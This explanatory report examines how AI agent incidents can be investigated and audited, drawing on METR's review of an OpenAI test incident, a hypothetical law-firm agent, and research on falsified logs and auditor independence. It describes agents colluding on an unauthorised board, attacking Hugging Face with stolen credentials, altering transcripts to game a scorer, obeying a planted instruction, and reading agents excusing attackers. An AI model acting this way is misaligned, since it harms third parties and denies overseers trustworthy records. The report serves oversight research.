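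METR's questions fall into two groups. Some concern what happened:

- Which models took part, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active?
- How did the agent's reasoning change during the incident?
- Did the agent try to deceive people, and did several copies of the model work together?
- Would the agent have done something worse in other circumstances?

Investigators would also ask whether particular training runs had rewarded the misbehaviour, whether it had emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would deal with its cause.

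After an incident, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would need permission to interview staff, and either complete transcripts or the environments in which the agents worked. They would also use AI classifiers to search the training data and count how often similar incidents occurred in training. In the most thorough investigations, researchers would remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner.

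Most of the questions about causes are meant for a developer. Zhao's firm has no access to its supplier's training data, so an investigator it hired could show that the agent had obeyed a planted sentence but not why the model was so easy to fool. That reason could matter a great deal in a dispute between the two companies. The questions also concern the model more than the company. To establish accountability, an investigator would also need to ask about people, such as who approved the agent's settings, who received the first warning and what they did about it.

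### The comparison with air accidents

In September 2026 Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called for a US federal body to investigate serious AI incidents. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they noted that the NTSB can issue subpoenas, question employees and hire outside experts, and that aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records. By contrast, as far as they knew, the only people who had examined OpenAI's July incident had done so at the company's discretion.

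Aviation also has better records than AI. Airliners carry separate flight data and cockpit sound recorders, both built to survive a crash. Aviation rules list the measurements that the data recorder must capture, and the NTSB reads the recorders in its own laboratory. The EU's AI Act doesn't specify which fields most high-risk systems must log. An AI company usually decides what to record, reads the record first, and chooses what to hand over. In October METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record their agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence.

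AI investigators have one advantage over air crash investigators, who can't repeat a crash to see what difference a faulty sensor made. If the agent has been preserved, they can rerun it on the same task as many times as their budget allows to test a suspected cause.

The comparison is less helpful on responsibility. The NTSB determines the probable cause of an accident but not who is liable, and US law keeps the board's own accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. Separating cause from liability makes it easier for airlines and manufacturers to be frank, but an injured passenger has to prove the case by other means. A similar body for AI would probably have to choose between candour from the company and findings that a victim could use in court. Arnold and Llerena propose other protections for companies. Investigations would begin only after clear triggers, cover only the incident,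 and keep some confidential information secret.

Plane crashes are also rare and hard to miss, whereas agents fail often and many of their failures leave no visible damage. A national board could investigate a few of the worst failures each year, but it would never hear of the press email. A firm like Zhao's would still have to investigate its own agent or hire someone to.

### Six days at OpenAI

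In early July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 communicated through an unauthorised message board, and some 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat on tasks that were often impossible. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. By the time OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, at least a week after the misbehaviour began, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. The agents were not acting for customers, but the problem with records is the same as in Zhao's firm, because OpenAI was both their developer and their operator and held nearly all the records of what they had done.

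OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation on 29 July, the day after METR published its proposal. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried it out. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which appeared on 26 August, sets out the terms in detail. The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but the company invited them back twice, for two days each time, after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it.

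OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the researchers. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The researchers concluded that it had. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way, and an agent given an impossible task tends to look for ways to cheat.

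The table compares what METR had asked for in July with what the researchers got.

| METR's proposal, July 2026 | The investigation at OpenAI, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | They could run GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5% of the agents, but not the internal research model that made up about 95% |
| Complete transcripts, or the agents' environments | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, covering a little over 90% of the activity on the message board |
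| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data and experiments on it | Out of scope |
| Whether the agents would have done something worse | Out of scope |
| Whether the company's planned remedies would work | Out of scope |

OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. That was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out the most direct way of learning why the model behaved as it did.

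OpenAI gave the researchers about $400,000 of free credits, which they spent on analysing the data, but did not otherwise pay for the investigation. It could redact any non-public information from the published report, although it had agreed at the outset that the researchers could describe the general scope and terms. It withheld some details of how it had trained and used the research model. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the researchers paraphrased others. OpenAI commented on drafts, and the researchers changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone as a result.

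### Checking whether the record was complete

On the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a selection can miss anything the company did not know to look for. On the third visit, OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a much simpler rule that covered any agent in the test appearing to have used the main message board during the attack.

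The researchers also had a copy of the board, with over 70,000 messages and files, and used it to check the transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had short gaps, so the researchers could read only a little over 90% of that activity. Zhao's firm could compare the gateway log with the agent log for the same purpose.

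The check couldn't cover information that agents exchanged on other services, though the researchers think this was a small minority of the exchanges. They considered it unlikely that agents had edited the board's contents before OpenAI copied them, but could not rule it out. Agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. The researchers found these changes minor and obvious, but may have missed subtler ones.

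The transcripts did not record the time of each action. OpenAI thought it infeasible to reconstruct the times given its deadline and computing power, so the researchers estimated them and tested their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for twenty actions. Responsibility often depends on the order of events, because a warning counts for more if it arrived before the damage. Requiring a timestamp on every entry would have removed this problem with almost no effort.

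### AI agents as the investigators' readers

Most of the transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Even at an average of one million tokens each, they would total roughly a billion words, about thirty years of full-time reading for one person. The researchers had six days on site, so they used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading.

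These agents were unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis that was often hard to follow, and they often failed to point out the most important findings. The researchers checked what they could by hand but had to defer to the agents on much of the rest. They believe a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

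The reading agents also tended to take the side of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. The agent summarising the episode did not clearly state that this was malicious and deceptive. The researchers had a second agent review the case, and it suggested that the summary might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because the attacker had approval from the other agents on the board.

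GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that had attacked Hugging Face. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any. A model from another company would have been a safer choice for at least part of the work, as a check on the rest. Investigators of larger incidents will probably face the same difficulty, since no human team could read the records of a thousand agents quickly enough to be useful. An ordinary operator's incident is much smaller, and one person could probably read the press email's transcript in an afternoon.

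Despite these weaknesses, the researchers reconstructed how the agents had organised themselves and when the attack began and ended. They also learned about intent, which a list of actions could not have shown. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined in because they thought it would help the group. Common Dreams wrote that the agents had hidden their behaviour from OpenAI's human workers, but in the cases METR saw, the agents' stated reason for tampering was always to fool the automatic scorer. That motive doesn't change the harm to Hugging Face, but it suggests different repairs than an attempt to deceive people would, starting with fixing tests that set impossible tasks.

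### Whether the terms precluded independence

Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee of the Senate's homeland security committee, opened his own investigation on 9 September. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*, his letter to OpenAI complained that the auditors could not query the model responsible for 95% of the attack, and that the company had redacted many important details about it. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. Both statements can be true, because how OpenAI trained the model matters a great deal for Hawley's questions and much less for the seven that METR had agreed to answer.

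Other critics argued online that nobody in another industry would call such an investigation independent. OpenAI had chosen the dates, could remove what it liked from the report, and could decline to invite the same people again or stop giving them free credits. OpenAI had revealed in a conference presentation that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July, but the agreed scope covered neither. Some critics thought METR should have publicly withdrawn once it learned how much the scope left out. They believed that by staying, it let OpenAI advertise outside scrutiny that it had not really undergone.

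METR's researchers anticipated part of this, saying from the start that the review would be brief and would not look for root causes, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* noted at the time. In the report, they stand by their substantive claims and credit OpenAI with answering questions openly and supplying more data on request. They think the wider data greatly strengthened the report and that the exercise set an excellent precedent.

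The researchers also acknowledge, unusually, that METR's dependence on good working relationships with AI companies affected judgement calls they made while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. This is probably a more serious problem than the redactions, because METR marked the important redactions, but readers can't tell where the researchers softened their wording to protect a relationship.

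Even so, Hawley relied on the report's figures for the scale and coordination of the attack when he opened his investigation. The terms probably limited which questions the researchers could answer more than they distorted the answers. Hawley alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. When the company became aware is central to accountability, but the researchers did not determine this because their scope excluded its safeguards and its handling of the incident. They had most of the agents' record, but the full record that supporters of post-hoc audit have in mind would also have to include the company's alerts, messages and decisions.

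### The Senate hearing

Chris Painter, METR's president, testified before Hawley's subcommittee on 30 September 2026. The witness list in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) also included Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, and Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University. Hawley said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined an invitation (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

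Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, wrote that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems doing. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that Painter urged the government and AI companies to tell the public more about what the most capable systems can do, how well safeguards work and when agents misbehave. He said others could learn from incidents such as the Hugging Face attack if companies were more open. He also warned that agents now act so fast and in such numbers that people often cannot supervise them in detail, so companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. The investigators' experience with GPT-5.6 Sol is good evidence for that warning.

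Several senators supported more public reporting. Hawley focused on liability, arguing that a company should pay for damage its AI causes, as the maker of any other faulty product would. These aims can conflict because a company that expects to pay for every incident it reveals has a reason to reveal fewer. A legal duty to report would weaken that incentive. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national rules that include incident reporting and independent assessments. The hearing ended without agreement on next steps.

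### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

Anthropic engaged METR in September to investigate its own agents' incidents, including the January break-in. The terms look considerably better than those at OpenAI. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. Anthropic promised broad access, including to employees who are allowed to share confidential information and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. With those transcripts, METR could investigate whether the incidents were part of a wider pattern, which it could not do at OpenAI.

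Eight weeks from the announcement fell in early November, but METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents by the start of December. On 5 November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. As The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out, that report is separate from the inquiry into the incidents. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the report, saying it could help competitors. If the company treats the incident findings the same way, readers will have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, even if METR itself sees nearly everything.

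## Can an operator's records settle what an agent did?

Even if METR gets everything it asks for at Anthropic, it will mostly read files that Anthropic's own systems wrote. People who favour technical verification or post-hoc audit tend to accept this if the files are good. Nian and colleagues expect the auditor to reach a verdict from the record alone. Zhao objects that a log written by the party under scrutiny cannot show that the party behaved well, even if nobody has altered it since. The experiments in *Hearsay* support Zhao's objection.

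The two camps overlap. Zhao is one of Nian's co-authors and presents the newer work as a continuation of their joint work. Both camps want operators to keep detailed, signed logs, but they disagree about what an auditor may conclude from a log when there is nothing to compare it with.

### The claim the firm should have made

The firm's statement, "a person approves every external email", sounds easy to check, but it leaves open what counts as approval, over what period, and where an auditor would look. Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when it fixes four things before anyone reads a record:

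- the policy, with its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the rule for deciding

Rewritten this way, the firm's claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm from 1 to 31 March complied with version 3 of policy P-7, the firm's rule on grants. A grant the agent obtained on its own behalf does not count. Three records would settle the claim: the agent's log, the authorization server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

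The new claim is narrower than the statement because it does not cover emails without attachments. The agent could paste a client's confidential paragraph into the body of an email and the claim would still be true. A careful client can at least notice this from the exact wording. Fixing in advance what counts as approval also helps after a complaint, when the firm has a strong incentive to argue that a click in the chat window had always counted.

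The auditor then reaches one of three verdicts:

- Contradicted: the records show that the agent took at least one action covered by the claim that broke the policy. If the breach is the absence of something, such as a grant, the log that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
- Supported: the evidence shows that the records captured every action covered by the claim, and each action met the policy.
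- Undecidable: the records establish neither, and the auditor names the one that is missing.

### Five states of the evidence

Zhao then takes the claim in this invented case through five states of the evidence.

In State A the auditor has only the configuration, which the operator wrote before the agent ran. It lets the agent email any address and includes an approval step. The auditor can conclude that the agent was able to write to the press. But a configuration doesn't record the emails an agent sends, so the auditor can't settle the claim about March.

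In State B the auditor also has the agent's, the authorization server's and the gateway's logs for the email of 4 March, which went out under a valid grant. The three logs agree on the recipient and the file, so this email met the policy. The auditor still has to match every other delivery in March before finding the claim supported.

State C is the press email of 6 March. The gateway's log shows the delivery, the agent's log has only the chat confirmation, and the authorization server's log has no grant. If the authorization server's log is complete for the period in which somebody could have issued a grant, the email broke the policy, and this one exception contradicts the claim about the whole month. That finding would not show that the employee never meant to send the file, or who should answer for it.

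State D concerns another email. The agent's log shows no grant for it and lacks the reference number that would link the entry to the other logs. The firm lost the authorization server's log for that hour while moving its storage. No surviving record contains a grant, but one may have existed, so the auditor should not report a violation. The verdict is undecidable, and the auditor reports the lost log separately as a failure of record-keeping.

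In State E, the firm hands over an agent log with valid signatures and an intact hash chain. The log lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway's log lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have sent the email from the same account. The authorization server holds no grant for this email, but the verdict is undecidable until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the program that connected to it, establishes who sent it.

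An operator that compared states C and E would have a reason to log less. In both, the gateway delivered an email for which nobody had issued a grant. The auditor can attribute the press email to the agent because the agent's own log records it. Without that entry, the press email would be in the same position as the fourth email, and the verdict would change from contradicted to undecidable.

Zhao proposes that the gateway record which program sent each email, so that the verdict no longer depends on the agent's entry. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when the record doesn't show what happened. A client choosing a supplier should probably treat "undecidable" as a failure whenever the supplier was responsible for keeping the record. A court would have to be more careful, because firms sometimes lose logs innocently.

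### Why the agent's log cannot support the claim

Zhao proves that a reliable auditor can find such a claim supported only if the evidence meets three conditions. The proofs use a simple model in which the agent and the team that runs it may leave actions out of their log but never invent any. Independent writers, such as the gateway and the authorization server, record accurately, and the agent's team cannot alter their records.

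Suppose an agent's log for March shows two emails, both with grants. The log would be the same if the agent had also sent a third email without a grant and left it out. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent the third email, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't. An auditor who has only this log must therefore answer "undecidable", even if the firm did nothing wrong.

To meet the first condition, coverage, the auditor needs evidence that would have revealed any extra email. One way to get it is to have something other than the agent record every action. The gateway's log is enough unless the agent can send email another way, such as through a webmail page in a browser.

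The second condition is that the independent records show that a person approved each action together with its arguments, which here are the recipient and the file. If the authorization server had logged only that the employee approved "send an email", its log would look the same whether the employee had agreed to send the file to the lawyer or to the press. A confirmation that only the agent's own interface records also fails this condition, because that record is not independent.

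The third condition is that the auditor checks completeness separately from integrity, because the signatures, the hash chain and any outside checkpoint all remain valid if the agent sends an email without logging it. When a firm advertises "complete and tamper-proof" logs, each claim therefore needs its own test.

These conditions are necessary but do not guarantee an answer, and the proofs are only as reliable as the model. If the dispute is with the whole firm, the gateway's log also belongs to the party under scrutiny, so the three matching records of State B no longer establish that the email of 4 March was in order.

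An operator's records are much more reliable when they contradict its account than when they support it, because a firm has little reason to forge evidence of its own violation. The records can therefore often settle a dispute against the operator, but seldom in its favour unless someone else holds a matching record.

### Falsified logs and the people who read them

*Hearsay* is named after the courtroom idea that what a party says about its own conduct does not prove it. The analogy is loose, since American courts regularly admit records that a company keeps routinely, unless there is a reason to distrust them. The paper's experiments test whether there is such a reason with records of what agents did. The researchers ran five coding-agent harnesses, the programs that pass messages between a model and its tools and write the log, on fourteen short programming tasks.

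The researchers first made one harness falsify its log as it went along. In fourteen runs it left out the model's reply, and in another fourteen it added a sentence the model never wrote. The harness's own hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

Some logs were also misleading when nobody had altered them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies, for this or one other reason, in 19 of its 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Across all five harnesses, the researchers found that 33 of 365 unaltered logs, or about 9%, would mislead a reader. Nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent. A reader could not have told which logs were misleading.

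They then tested whether a careful reader can spot a falsified log. They copied 115 logs and made one change to each copy by deleting an entry, inventing one, or editing one, for example so that a failed test appeared to have passed. They refined the changes until a strong AI model that saw both versions side by side could not pick out the altered one more often than chance. Three AI models and a panel of people then read the logs one at a time.

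| Reader | Altered logs it called altered | Clean logs it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Three people, by majority | 37% | 10% |

Gemini detected the most alterations, but it also wrongly flagged two in five unaltered logs. The human readers were volunteers whom the researchers knew, so a professional investigator with more time might do better. The changes were also deliberately subtle, and cruder ones would probably be easier to detect.

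Other results favour the supporters of audit. The AI readers named the fault the agent had been dealing with in 74% to 91% of runs when they had the log, against 17% or less when they saw only the finished code. An honest log is therefore very useful for working out what went wrong. But the readers were much worse at judging how far to trust the log. All three models overstated the share of their evidence that rested on something other than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points.

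### A second record

The researchers also kept a second record, outside the harness, of every message between the harness and the model, every program the harness started, and every file that changed. Software then compared the two records. Anything only in the outside record had been omitted from the harness's log, and anything only in the harness's log had been invented or edited.

The test covered 84 runs and used comparison rules fixed beforehand. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and reported no invented content in the 84 unaltered logs. It reported omissions in 15 of those logs, and these were real cases where SWE-agent had dropped tool calls.

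The researchers next tried to beat their own method. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed test into a pass before either the model or the log received the result, so the messages to the model contained the same false result. The record of programs still held the test's original failure code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. In another, they gave an AI model the comparison rules and asked it to add entries that would go unnoticed. It succeeded in all 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from the log. After the researchers changed one line of the rules, it failed in all 50 attempts of the next round. A harness could still rewrite the text of a run's last tool output undetected, because that output never goes back to the model and the outside record has only a success or failure code for it.

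All of this assumes that whoever runs the outside record is honest, which is in doubt when a firm's client is the one complaining. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing the outside record with the copies that the model's supplier keeps of each call. All 708 calls in these runs matched byte for byte. If Zhao's firm rents its model and the supplier keeps such copies, an auditor could establish that the model had issued a call to send this file to the press address. The copies would not show whether the gateway delivered the email or whether anyone approved it, and a firm that runs a model on its own machines would have no such copies.

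The tasks lasted at most seven minutes and involved only coding agents. An office agent that works all day across email, calendars and payments has many more ways to act outside the record. It also leaves more traces with other companies, such as banks and mail providers, which may fill some of the gaps in the record.

### The missing field

A log that nobody has falsified can still be useless if it lacks the right information. Nian and colleagues set out five dimensions of auditability, one for each part of their audit verdict.

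| Dimension | The auditor's question | What they measure | How a log can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The share of relevant actions in the log, and the share of required details for each | It shows that the agent queried a database, but not the query or the data that came back |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The share of phases recorded, such as retries, approvals and hand-offs | It gives no sign of whether an approval step never happened or merely went unrecorded |
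| Policy checkability | Can the auditor decide whether the action complied? | The share of rules that the log can decide | It has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The share of actions with the full chain of responsibility | It names the agent that made the call, but not the one that set the task |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the log? | The level of protection, from none to signed | Anyone with access to the database can edit it |

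A log can do well on four of these and fail the fifth. Nian and colleagues argue that a defensible verdict requires all five, though they have no formal proof that the list is complete.

A small proposition about missing fields can be proved. Let π be a rule that software can apply, such as "no attachment may go to an address outside the firm without a grant", and let L be the log. If the rule needs a certain field, and that field is missing from every entry that could bear on the rule, then π(L) = ⊥, where ⊥ means undecidable, no matter how many entries the log has.

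They admit that this is not a deep result, but its practical effect is large. Suppose the firm's email log omitted recipients. Even with two million entries, the auditor could not tell whether the agent wrote only to the outside lawyer, whether it avoided personal accounts, or whether it ever wrote to a journalist. The minimum audit fields in the IETF draft have this gap. An operator who chooses the fields also determines, perhaps without realising it, which rules anyone will be able to check later.

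Gaps in a log are easy to fix early. A firm can go through its written policies, list the details that each rule depends on, and start logging them. If last March's entries left out the recipient, no one can add it now unless another system kept it.

### Accurate records of part of the subject

An entry with every field and a valid signature can still cover less than it appears to. Ghanem and Al-Bander give an example from Joel Hillier of Certisyn, a provider of verification infrastructure, who applied their evidence grades to his company's own systems. Certisyn's software had visited 3,413 public web addresses 4,734 times and stored a fingerprint of each page, but it stopped reading any page at 8,388,608 bytes, roughly eight megabytes.

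Hillier had to exclude 82 addresses, about 2.4%, because the software might have read only part of each page. For 74 of them, it had received exactly the eight-megabyte maximum, and the other eight exceeded that limit once decompressed. A fingerprint of a cut-off page accurately represents only the part that the software read. The company could sign the fingerprint, lodge it with a witness and produce it on attested hardware, which would meet the top evidence grade, but it would still be evidence only about the first eight megabytes.

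In a second measurement, 294 of the 298 pages whose fingerprint had changed between visits were exactly the same length as before. Software that compared only lengths would have missed nearly 99% of the changes.

The same thing could happen at Zhao's firm. Suppose the gateway computed its hash from only the first eight megabytes of each attachment. The employee approves a long file with an empty appendix, and the agent sends a version whose appendix lists the clients' names. If the two files differ only after the cut-off, the hashes match and the email appears to comply.

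Ghanem and Al-Bander want every record that an audit opinion relies on to state whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what it left out and why. Without that statement, they would limit the auditor's conclusions to the part that the system observed. This is a good rule and takes very little effort to follow. The figures show that better signatures would not reveal this fault, but they come from a company's assessment of itself and concern web pages, so they do not show how often agents' logs have it.

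Reasoning transcripts are also becoming weaker evidence of why an agent acted. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

### When the logs are gone

Sometimes no log survives, as when staff paste an agent's text into a report or ticketing system without recording which agent wrote it. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether an auditor could still work out which of several agents had written each part.

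The method has to be in place before the agents write the text. Each agent has a secret key that shifts its choice of words too little for a reader to notice but enough to leave a statistical pattern. An auditor with a register of the keys goes through the finished text, measures which key best fits each stretch, and marks the points where the best fit changes.

The researchers tested the method on teams of four, five and six agents, arranged in a chain, a star around one coordinator, or a tree. Across these nine settings, it assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. Other ways of marking text reached 74% to 84%. Two AI models given only the unmarked text reached at most 32%. The marking did not significantly change the agents' scores on two sets of mathematical problems.

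Knowing who wrote a passage helps to establish who caused a failure, but it isn't enough. To test whether a language model could identify the responsible agent, the researchers gave it transcripts of failed tasks for which that agent was already known. The model either read the whole transcript at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly split it in half and kept the half it judged to contain the mistake. The table gives the percentage of failures for which it named the right agent.

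| How the model read the transcript | Agents' names intact, no marking | Names removed, no marking | Names removed, marking used |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 54.3% | 4.2% | 24.5% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 0% | 21.5% |
| Narrowing down by halves | 44.1% | 0% | 22.0% |

When the transcript names nobody, a model unsurprisingly struggles to identify the agent at fault. The marks clearly help, but even with them the model was wrong in at least three cases out of four. The results with the names intact may be more worrying, since a model with the full transcript still blamed the wrong agent about half the time or more. Good logs do not make responsibility obvious when several agents work together, at least to an automated reader.

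The method also requires every agent to cooperate and someone to keep the register of keys. Heavy rewriting wears the pattern away, and the researchers did not test attempts to remove or forge it. For Zhao's firm, the marks could identify which agent wrote a paragraph in the body of the email. They would not help with the attachment if a person had written it, or show whether anybody had approved sending it. Nian and colleagues say that this kind of recovery cannot check policies and is no substitute for good logging.

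### The test that would settle it

Zhao proves that an auditor cannot draw certain conclusions from an agent's log alone. The proofs do not establish how often this matters in practice, and nobody has yet run a full audit that would. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not taken any deployed system from its records to a defensible verdict. Zhao has not tested the three-verdict method either, but describes how to test it.

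The researchers would run an agent with complete reference records and plant known violations. They would then damage the evidence in controlled ways, by deleting a field, a whole log or the independent record, or by cutting entries from the agent's log and signing it again. Auditors would get the remaining evidence. The researchers would count how often the auditors reached the right verdict, how often they correctly answered "undecidable", and how often they reported a violation that had not happened. They would also time each check.

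*Hearsay* ran a similar test with falsified logs, but its readers had to judge whether someone had altered a log, not whether the agent had broken a rule. The new test should use ordinary office agents. Some auditors should receive a gateway log that the firm has doctored, to put them in the position of an outsider in a dispute with the whole firm.

If auditors with only the signed agent log reached the right verdict almost as often as those who also had an independent record, the supporters of good logging would be right for most practical purposes, despite what the proofs rule out. If auditors with only the log often answered "supported" for months that contained a planted violation, buyers and insurers should stop accepting signed logs as proof of good conduct. Any firm whose email passes through a gateway could run a small part of this test now by comparing one month of the gateway's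 log with the agent's log and publishing the number of emails that appear in only one.

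## How independent must the checker be?

Zhao's firm could compare the two logs itself and publish the result, but a sceptical client would ask who had compared them. The established test in accountants' professional codes is whether an auditor has any interest or relationship that could compromise its judgement, and the answer is yes or no. Most rules about AI also treat independence as a yes-or-no matter. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the UK government's AI Risk Management Toolkit of September 2026 recommends testing by people "independent from the AI project team" but does not specify how independent they should be.

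Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that judging independence with a yes or no is too crude for AI agents. An auditor with no financial tie to Zhao's firm might search the firm's documents with an AI tool built on the same model as the agent, and the tool could follow the same hidden instruction. The firm might also have rewritten the logs the auditor reads. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three scales: who controls the auditor, which technical components the auditor shares with the agent, and who could have altered the evidence. On the evidence scale, a signed log gets grade 1 without an outside witness and grade 2 with one.

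On the accountants' view, a contract and a list of shareholdings can settle whether the auditor is independent. But if independence is a matter of degree, a firm that hires an expensive outsider may still end up with an auditor who has very little of it.

### Control and components

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent itself, or the people who run it | The same model family and version, instructions, safety filters, tools and hosting |
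| 1 | A second team in the same organisation, with the same reporting line | The tools, filters or hosting, but not the version of the model |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company hires and pays | At most a cloud provider |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator or insurer, which appoints and pays the auditor and gives it enforceable access | No component that learned from data; the records reach the auditor by a separate route, and outsiders can confirm which components each side uses |

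The component scale covers only software. A person who opens and reads the attachment shares nothing on the list with the agent. A hand-written program that matches grants to deliveries shares only its data source, so it inherits any fault in the software that supplies the records. If either side refuses to disclose its components, the component grade cannot exceed 1.

The control scale can be hard to apply. Ghanem and Al-Bander give grade 3 to the notified bodies that certify some high-risk systems under the EU AI Act. But a provider can generally choose its notified body and pays for the assessment, so grade 2 seems to fit their own definitions better.

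An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. Ghanem and Al-Bander reason that someone seeking an undeserved good report needs to defeat only one safeguard. A captured auditor will approve any report, an auditor with the agent's blind spots will miss what the agent missed, and doctored records can support any account of events. An audit therefore gets 0 if the auditor runs the agent's own model on the agent's own account of events, even if a regulator appointed the auditor. METR's investigation at OpenAI would probably get 2 for control but only 0 or 1 overall, because a model that took part in the attack did most of the reading.

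### Two checkers with the same blind spot

The case for grading components rests on simple probability. Suppose an agent misses a hidden instruction in 20 of every 100 documents that contain one, and an AI auditor reading the same documents also misses 20. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss the instruction in 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of these documents.

If the misses tend to fall on the same documents, the figure is higher. Let pA and pB be the two miss rates and ρ the correlation between the misses, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. The correlation is defined as the covariance, Pr(both miss) − pA·pB, divided by the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no event with probability p is √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives:

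Pr(both miss) = pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1 − pA)·pB(1 − pB))

With both miss rates at 0.2, the part after the plus sign is ρ × 0.16.

| Correlation ρ | Documents in 100 that both miss | Of the agent's 20 misses, the number the auditor catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |

The auditor is equally accurate in every row, but it adds different amounts to the agent's own checking, and in the last row it adds nothing.

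Hiring more auditors of the same kind helps less than hiring auditors whose results are uncorrelated. If each pair of n auditors has correlation ρ, the variance of their average result is (1 + (n − 1)ρ) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. Their average is therefore only as precise as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) uncorrelated auditors. Survey researchers use the same formula because ten people from one household reveal less about a city than ten strangers do. With ρ at 0.5, ten auditors are equivalent to about 1.8 uncorrelated ones, and adding more can never bring the equivalent above two.

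Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest that every auditor built on a given model will miss some of the same faults. For example, one instruction might fool a whole model family. Adding more of these auditors could never push the miss rate below the share of faults they all miss, but a single auditor with different components might.

Nobody knows how large that share is. Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations, showed that data on pairs of auditors are not enough to determine it. Two models of the errors can make identical predictions for pairs, while one predicts that nine auditors will all miss 4.6% of faults and the other predicts 0.9%. Telling the models apart requires testing three or more auditors at once.

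### The 5.9% figure

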